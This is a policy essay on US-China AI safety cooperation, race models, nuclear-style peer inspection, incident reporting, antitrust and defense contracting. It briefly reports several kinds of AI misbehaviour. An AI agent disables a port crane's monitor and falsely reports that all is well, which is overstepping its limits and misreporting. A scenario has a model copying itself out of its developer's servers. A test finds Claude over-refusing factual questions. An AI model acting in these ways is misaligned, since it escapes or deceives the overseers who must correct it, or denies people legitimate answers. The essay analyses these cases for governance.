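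Although verification equipment is complex, rivals can design it together from the beginning, and neither has to reveal how it protects its own models. They also need to understand the device equally well, because neither will trust one that the other built alone. American and Chinese laboratories put verification technology on their list of topics in the 1990s for a similar purpose. Complexity, which Ding's theory treats as an obstacle to sharing, appears to be a bigger obstacle when one side already has a secret solution than when both start without one.

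*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva security institute GCSP, is more optimistic. It argues that governments are converging on the same few dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It identifies testing before release as the strongest area of agreement. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary program giving the government up to 30 days of access to advanced models before release. In China, a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI also calls for testing for extreme risks first.

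Similar rules could make cooperation easier, because both sides would already have test results to discuss. But they do not show that anyone is sharing those results, and two countries can test for the same danger for years without doing so. The American order concerns access for the US government, and it rejects mandatory licensing.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The Biden administration held one formal round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University. Officials held the first session shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI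 guardrails*.

The September summit produced the clearest written commitments. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the White House and China's State Council that mostly match. They established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session due by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

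In the American statement the channel is for "super intelligence", and in the Chinese one it is for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use the American term. Trump uses it as another name for AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But if an ordinary chatbot caused an accident, an official who did not want to report the accident could argue that the chatbot was not superintelligent.

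The quoted commitments also leave out what counts as an incident, who has to report it and how quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and risk war. GCSP suggests a definition of AI incidents that includes stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and a serious loss of control, with reporting within about 72 hours. That would be quick enough for an investigation but too slow to help contain a cyberattack that is still spreading.

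Companies will often know about an AI incident before their governments do. California's law requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but the federal government would still need to hear of them before it could use a channel between Washington and Beijing. A Chinese developer would have to decide whether to report a failure to officials who can block its products. The channel will carry little safety information unless companies have reasons to tell their own governments about incidents.

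A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Beijing could likewise leave the AI channel unanswered during the kind of crisis it was meant for. Regular messages about small failures might help by getting officials used to the channel when little is at stake.

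Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible, since two governments can reach an agreement without making a global rule, but they leave the guardrails vague.

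The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite promise. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting.

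Like the locks of 1962, human involvement is a concept simple enough to share without exchanging designs. But neither country can tell from outside whether the other's officers examine each AI recommendation or approve hundreds an hour. The promise to keep humans involved would mean more if both militaries described how they train officers to refuse a recommendation.

The talks have not slowed the competition over technology. The United States tightened its chip controls four days before the Shenzhen summit, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new limits as a test of the improved relationship. So far the two governments have agreed to talk about safety and report incidents, but not to share safety technology.

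### Which experts are still in contact?

Unofficial meetings have continued when official ones stopped. After Hecker left Los Alamos for Stanford, he could meet Chinese weapons scientists again because the meetings were no longer between government laboratories. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes technical work from 2014 to 2020 on dangers such as nuclear terrorism. The participants worked through scenarios together and brought in younger specialists, and both sides passed what they learned to their governments.

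Another nuclear group met near Beijing on July 28 and 29, 2026, at a training center the United States and China had opened ten years earlier. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that organized the meeting with two Chinese institutions, says strategic competition has derailed official work on nuclear security. The experts discussed how AI could help detect intruders at nuclear sites. This gives specialists from both countries a practical reason to compare AI systems, though for securing nuclear sites rather than making frontier models safe.

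The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Since 2023, leading Chinese and Western scientists have also met unofficially through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Their joint statements have called for limits on dangerous behavior, such as AI systems copying themselves without permission. Most participants in these dialogues are senior researchers, who can agree on principles but may not run a developer's safety tests themselves.

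A broader example is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the program behind it. Contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The report favors a framework centered on the United Nations, which would be hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to global rules.

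Hecker cites Brad Roberts's review of years of semi-official nuclear dialogues between the two countries. Roberts found that the dialogues helped each side understand the other's terms and fears, but produced no lasting changes in policy and did little to reduce mistrust. AI dialogues may have the same limits. Ding's reasoning implies that they are still useful, because engineers who have already argued over a test result will be better prepared if their governments ever ask them to investigate a failure together.

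The problem is getting the right engineers to meet. China restricted foreign travel by nuclear specialists after 2013, so Stanford held most of its workshops at its center at Peking University. AI researchers could meet there too, now that Beijing limits their travel. The American participants could discuss published research, but their employers' lawyers would probably want to know who else was attending.

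## Would fewer companies on each side compete less and share more about safety?

Two American AI companies can usually share information about a failure without government permission. They may not want to, because each would be helping the company most likely to take its customers. Consolidation could change that, since a company with fewer rivals might feel less pressure to rush out a model and would have fewer others to persuade before agreeing on a test or a warning system. Researchers have studied the pressure to rush with formal models of technology races. The best evidence on sharing comes from American nuclear power, where more than 50 companies learned to inspect one another.

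### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

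A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility toward that rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ represents how much ability matters compared with dropping precautions. When μ is small, a team can overtake almost anyone by dropping its precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. It also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. It stops lowering its safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, or se/μ = 1/n. This gives s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

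If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. When μ is below en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)].

If everyone's capability is public, the best team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it chooses. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, because any more safety would tempt the second team to take more risk to win. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when μ is no larger than e. When μ is larger, the chance is higher than this formula gives by (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ].

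With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams and for six teams, which could represent three companies in each bloc.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Six teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Six teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 83% | 0% | 67% |
| Only their own | 67% | 86% | 56% | 76% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 86% | 42% | 72% |

The percentages depend on the choice of μ, so they are useful for comparing situations but not for forecasting. Six teams are more dangerous than two in every row, and less hostility always reduces the danger. The danger is lowest when teams have no information, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether taking a risk would benefit it.

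Adding teams can occasionally make disaster less likely. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, when teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.7% with six. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team rarely beats five others.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the competitor with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the state with the lower score can still win. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁)/[exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]. Here m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead counts. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10.

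More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless the race is very decisive. In the example they plot, secrecy becomes safer once m, the measure of decisiveness, passes 6.

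The missile race of the 1950s shows the danger of a hidden gap between rivals. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give way. American officials believed their country was far behind and built missiles quickly. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either state's carelessness can cause a disaster, not just the winner's. If both states' precautions affect the risk equally and hostility is total, a state that doesn't know its own capability invests half as much in safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This version fits AI better than the original, since the second-best developer's model can also escape or help someone build a weapon.

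Public tests make the gap between American and Chinese models fairly visible, and Epoch AI put it at seven months on average. In these theoretical models, a visible gap of that size is less dangerous than a tie, and mergers could close it. Suppose Chinese developers pooled their chips and cut the American lead, Δ, from 0.5 to 0.1. With capabilities public and e = 1, the leader's safety would also fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) similarly find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a moderately hostile state that is behind holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up.

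### What if mergers end the race only inside each bloc?

If three companies in each bloc merged into one, six teams would become two. In the no-information case with e = 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 83% to 50%. A drop that large requires mergers on both sides. If three American companies merged while ten Chinese ones stayed separate, the number of teams would fall from 13 to 11, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 92% to 91%.

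Mergers within each bloc would still reduce the chance of disaster under the formula, even though they would remove the rivals a company fears least. An American company probably fears a Chinese victory more than a victory by another American company, but the formula allows for unequal hostility if e is a team's average hostility toward its rivals. A company with no hostility toward two domestic rivals (e = 0) and full hostility toward three foreign ones (e = 1) has an average of 0.6. With six such companies the chance of disaster is 72%, which is higher than it would be if they merged down to two.

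The mergers raise the risk of disaster only if they make the blocs much more hostile to each other. The risk depends on hostility (e) times the number of teams (n), so going from six teams to two lowers it unless hostility more than triples. For example, six teams with e = 0.3 have a 44% chance of disaster, while two teams with e = 1 have a 50% chance. A merged national champion might adopt its government's view that the other side must not win, though the race models provide no evidence of how likely this is.

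*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result in a different way, using an economic model. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

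A lab in this model delays by a month only if the delay reduces the industry's accumulated danger by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the commercial winner. With three labs and Gan's values, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the pace for all the labs, the threshold would be r, or 0.25%, because no lab could gain a head start and the rule would be based on the danger to everyone.

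| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an input Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan lowers it to 25%, a common rule still cuts the risk to about 4%. The result that more labs make each lab race harder also depends on assuming that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each lab adds its own danger instead, labs don't necessarily race harder as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

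The labs in Gan's model are all in one country. A single American developer with no foreign rival would have the same incentives as labs under the common rule. With one equally capable Chinese rival, it would be in a two-lab race, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53% instead of 6%. Most of the benefit comes from ending the race altogether, which mergers inside each bloc cannot do. Nor can restraint by one company. If one of Gan's three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would slow only a little, and the industry would get 27% of the benefit.

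All of these results depend on the assumption that caution slows a company down. A merged company would have more chips and engineers, so it might be able to move faster and test more thoroughly at the same time. But it could also use all of those extra resources to go faster. Gan finds that when safety research becomes more productive, labs speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Sharing safety information would also make safety research more productive, so it should still reduce risk, but by less than if the labs kept to their old pace.

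### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Because their instruments were misleading, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and because the reactor was running at only 9% power, it suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core.

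Babcock & Wilcox had supplied only nine of the reactors then running in the United States, but it did not pass the warning to the operators of the others. On March 28, 1979, a similar valve stuck open at one of them, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine Nautilus. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

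INPO sends about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years, including engineers from other utilities, who take ideas home. They spend about two weeks watching the staff work, and INPO then gives the plant a confidential grade from 1 to 5. It also collects reports of failures and mistakes from all the plants and sends out warnings with recommended changes. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by Joseph Rees, describes a yearly meeting where chief executives learned how their plants ranked and those with bad grades had to face the others.

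The typical American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO was not the only cause of this improvement, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also required better training and control rooms after Three Mile Island.

The system has missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO's visitors nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it. INPO's confidentiality may let operators speak more freely, but it also makes such misses harder for outsiders to spot. People living near a plant can't see its grade, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold reports INPO gave it voluntarily.

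### Why the utilities cooperated

Nuclear utilities shared a reputation. After Three Mile Island, people who feared one reactor tended to fear them all, and another accident could have shut down well-run plants elsewhere. Each utility therefore had a reason to care how a company across the country trained its operators.

The utilities also shared the cost of accidents. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums. If a large accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law requires every operator to contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors.

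The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, could not fine or close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could. INPO spent years criticizing the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism had far more effect once the plant could not reopen without the NRC's approval. INPO sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing letter about its management, and the company's president and chairman both left soon afterward.

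Unlike AI companies, most utilities in 1979 were also regional monopolies, so a utility could explain how to prevent a valve failure without losing customers to another that listened. INPO continued to work after many American power markets opened to competition in the late 1990s, but by then it had existed for almost 20 years, and the insurance and the regulator were still in place.

A small number of companies cannot explain INPO's success, because more than 50 utilities took part at the beginning. The warning about the valve did not spread even among the operators of nine reactors all from one supplier, and the three services that fly the Osprey shared what they learned just as poorly.

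### What do AI companies tell each other?

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to INPO in AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in 2023 to advance safety research, develop best practices and ease information sharing, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum said all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI.

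The agreement covers much of what a developer would want to know from its rivals, such as a new way to get around a model's safeguards. But the forum publishes little about what its members exchange, and it does not inspect or grade them. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members when the companies signed the agreement.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did something closer to an INPO visit. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and in August each published useful results that were slightly embarrassing to the other. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

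The exercise also showed the limits of goodwill between competitors. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep allowing safety tests. The companies chose which models to submit for testing, and neither had to fix anything, whereas an INPO team returns to a nuclear plant in two years to check whether it has improved.

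AI developers share a reputation to some extent. After the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in, the White House set terms for the most powerful models in general. But one company's trouble can also help a competitor, as when the Pentagon turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. AI developers have no shared accident fund, and some American insurers have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies.

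### What do they have to tell governments?

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health.

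California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it outside a test to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The case of the AI agent that turned off a port's crane monitor and reported that all was well would probably fall outside this definition, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived the port's managers rather than its developer. INPO was built to collect that kind of near miss. The operators at Three Mile Island needed the information from one such near miss, at Davis-Besse in 1977.

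Information reported under these laws also goes to a government rather than to other developers. California will publish an anonymized summary once a year, starting in 2027. That may help legislators, but a rival developer whose AI agents operate cranes needs to be warned the same week a problem is reported.

Even these duties may not last. State lawmakers adopted scores of AI laws over three years, some with reporting requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025). In March 2026, the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws with a national standard, according to the firm's *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws* (2026). If Congress did so without adding its own reporting rule, it would end the only current US incident-reporting requirements specific to frontier developers.

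### When does cooperation become collusion?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or output. Courts judge many other kinds of cooperation case by case, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Warning competitors about a security flaw is fairly safe legally. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. Agreeing with competitors to delay new models is much riskier, because it looks like an agreement to limit output.

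Such an agreement may be illegal even if it is well intended. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that competitors may not defend an agreement to limit competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

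Courts have reason to be suspicious of technical cooperation between competitors, since car companies have used it to hold back pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers, which had agreed to share pollution-control technology, of using the agreement to delay installing it. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both agreements involved very few companies, which made them easier to reach and to keep.

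The carmakers' case illustrates a risk of sharing in general. A company that must share every improvement gains little from making one first. Gan relies on this effect to slow capability research, and finds that labs that published all their capability findings at once would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. The same effect could slow safety research if developers had been competing to have the safest model. Sharing failures and warnings carries less of this risk than agreeing to install the same safeguards at the same time.

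Having few companies also makes regulators more wary. Under federal guidelines in force until December 2024, antitrust agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The three leading American developers together would have been far above that limit. The agencies then withdrew the guidelines, leaving companies with less advice.

The developers have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The administration does not think the industry is too concentrated at present. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies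 Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), a White House economic official counts at least five frontier labs and welcomes the way they keep overtaking one another, although that is the most dangerous case in Gan's model.

A narrower exemption has more support. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill covering AI companies that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favor legislation to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety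 Risks* (2025) discusses new laws and guidance from regulators.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Sharing safety warnings and agreeing to slow down seem different enough to treat separately. Companies can warn each other about a dangerous fault and still compete as hard as ever, so a narrow exemption would probably be enough for warnings. A joint slowdown restricts what customers can buy, so there is a stronger case for leaving that decision to a government, as proposals for government-paced development would.

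### The plans that developers have not compared

Most leading developers have published a safety policy listing which dangerous abilities would trigger stricter precautions. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits them for clear triggers and for promises to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards. But each policy covers one company's own decisions, and none covers what the companies would do together if prevention failed.

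In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to improve itself. Suppose the copy is running on rented cloud servers. The developer would want the cloud company to shut the servers down, but might first need to prove that the copy is there. Other developers would want to know how the model got out, in case theirs could do the same. The government might want the servers left on as evidence. If none of them knows the others' plans, they will have to start settling these disagreements while the copy is still running.

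Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their plans for such scenarios in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and contradictions. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. Nobody has tried this for AI, and Mengesha acknowledges that companies like to keep their plans vague to preserve their freedom to bargain.

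Some existing policies also respond to competitors in a less helpful way. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reaches the same dangerous capability without them. This provision follows the logic of the race models, in which one company's carelessness gives another a reason to be careless.

The White House has since brought the main American companies together. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating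 ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Self-policing is not a fatal objection to the accord, since INPO is self-policing too. But the two differ in who sees the results and what happens next. Under the accord, an outside auditor examines each company, and a committee of that company's own board oversees the outcome. The accord does not require audit results to be public, and it sets no penalties. At INPO, the other chief executives learn a plant's grade, the insurer takes it into account when setting premiums, and the NRC can close the plant.

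### Does a small number help on its own?

Coordinating on safety is easier in some ways when there are few companies. Three developers form three pairs that need to trust each other, while ten form 45. A small group could agree within a week on a common form for reporting near misses. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that when there are few labs, they can easily find partners and notice when someone breaks an agreement, but that setting up and verifying each deal still costs money.

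A small group of companies could also agree to report very little. The carmakers show that a few companies can cooperate closely and leave the public worse off, and the Osprey services and Babcock & Wilcox show that a few organizations can fail to cooperate at all. In each case the outcome depended on what the participants stood to lose. Having fewer companies seems to make it easier for them to do what they already want. In the race models, having fewer rivals reduces the pressure to cut corners, but the models don't include a company's decision to admit a mistake.

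Mergers alone would therefore probably not lead AI developers to share much about safety. A government could create some of the missing pressure by requiring insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's. Each developer would carry its own coverage for a serious accident, and all of them would contribute if the damage exceeded that coverage. A developer that might have to pay for damage caused by a competitor's runaway agent would have a reason to ask how the competitor tests its agents and to share what it had learned from testing its own.

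Such a fund would be easier to start with three companies than with 50, but more fragile. When more than 50 utilities share a bill, one can go bankrupt without endangering the fund. With three developers, the company that caused the accident might be unable to pay, and the government would have to cover its share or let a national champion fail. Chinese developers would be outside an American fund, so the fund would give nobody a financial reason to warn them.

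## Who controls whom when a state depends on a few AI companies?

Compulsory insurance, like any safety rule, works only if the government can make companies obey it. Enforcement is harder when the government cannot do without a company. A company may also depend so heavily on the government that it has to follow instructions it considers unsafe.

### When neither side can walk away

American rocket launches show how a state can lose its power to punish a supplier. In 2003 the Air Force concluded that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents during a competition for military launches. It moved about $1 billion worth of launches to Lockheed Martin and suspended Boeing's launch business from new government contracts for 20 months. It could do this because Lockheed Martin also had a rocket. In 2006 the two companies merged their rocket businesses into a joint venture,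 with the Pentagon's support. Until the Air Force certified SpaceX in 2015, suspending that venture would have left the military with no other American company to launch its largest satellites.

SpaceX then became hard to replace. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were too important to cancel.

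### The Pentagon's lost expertise

A government with few suppliers can still supervise them closely if it employs people who understand the work. Mullins thinks the usual story of the 1993 dinner neglects this. Between 1989 and 1999, cuts halved the Pentagon's acquisition workforce, the people who plan, negotiate and manage its purchases, and Congress wanted some of those cuts. In 1995 Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House subcommittee on procurement, complained that the Pentagon was full of "shoppers and buyers". The House version of that year's defense bill would have cut 30,000 acquisition workers within a year, and the final law cut 15,000.

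The government was also giving more of its own work to contractors, which could be hard to reverse. In 1982 Northrop won a contract for food, maintenance and other services at Fort Eustis, an Army base in Virginia, by bidding $13.9 million less than the estimated cost of using government employees. Northrop ended up costing $600,000 more than government employees would have. By the time the contract ended, the government had lost the staff it needed to compete for the next one.

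In the 1990s the Navy similarly cut most of its architects and engineers, and Mullins says this is one reason it now struggles to buy ships on time and within budget. The Pentagon later rebuilt some of its workforce, but from 2001 to 2015 staff numbers grew by 21% while the value of its contracts grew by 43%.

Mullins argues that such long-term trends did at least as much damage as the decisions of 1993. The argument is historical, and Mullins does not measure the effect of lost staff separately from that of mergers. Carril and Duggan's study of the mergers cannot show whether Mullins is right either, because comparing markets would miss harm from staff cuts that affected them all. But the Shuttle program supports Mullins's argument, since NASA found it harder to judge its contractor's work after losing its own engineers.

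Governments have less expertise to lose in AI, because they have never built frontier models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired researchers from leading developers, which shows that a government can recruit expertise. It would have to keep recruiting, because knowledge of one generation of models soon goes out of date.

### Who answers for an unsafe weapon?

Courts can sometimes do what an understaffed buyer cannot, but American law limits lawsuits over military equipment. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned in the cockpit. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000.

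In the case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned officials of any danger that only it knew about. This rule, known as the government contractor defense, has since protected the Osprey's makers.

The majority reasoned that military design involves choices between safety and performance in combat, and that officials should make those choices without a jury overruling them. It also reasoned that contractors who had to pay damages would pass the cost on to the government through higher prices. The duty to warn exists because the defense would otherwise reward a contractor for keeping quiet. But service members generally can't sue the government over injuries from their service, so when the defense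 applies, an injured Marine may have nobody to sue.

It is unclear how well this defense would fit AI. A developer that trains a general-purpose model chooses the design itself, so the government has approved few precise specifications. A company that builds a targeting system to the Pentagon's detailed requirements would have a stronger claim. A developer that removed a safeguard on the Pentagon's orders might too, if it had first warned officials in writing about the danger. The law would then encourage companies to warn the government but leave officials free to ignore the warning.

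Secrecy can keep a case from getting even that far. In 1948 an Air Force bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine people, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said releasing it would endanger national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court let the agency withhold the report, although no judge had read it. The report, made public decades later, described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to install heat shields that its own orders required, but contained little about the secret equipment.

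Some confidentiality helps safety. Military investigators promise it to witnesses so that crews will admit mistakes, and nuclear operators speak more freely to INPO because it keeps what they say confidential. But secrecy about AI can also keep a developer from learning how its model is used. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the instructions that military users give to its model Claude, and a monitor that scores the risk of those instructions does not send the scores to the company. If Claude failed dangerously on a classified network, Anthropic would learn of it only if the Pentagon chose to tell the company.

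### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

The same court order describes in detail how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

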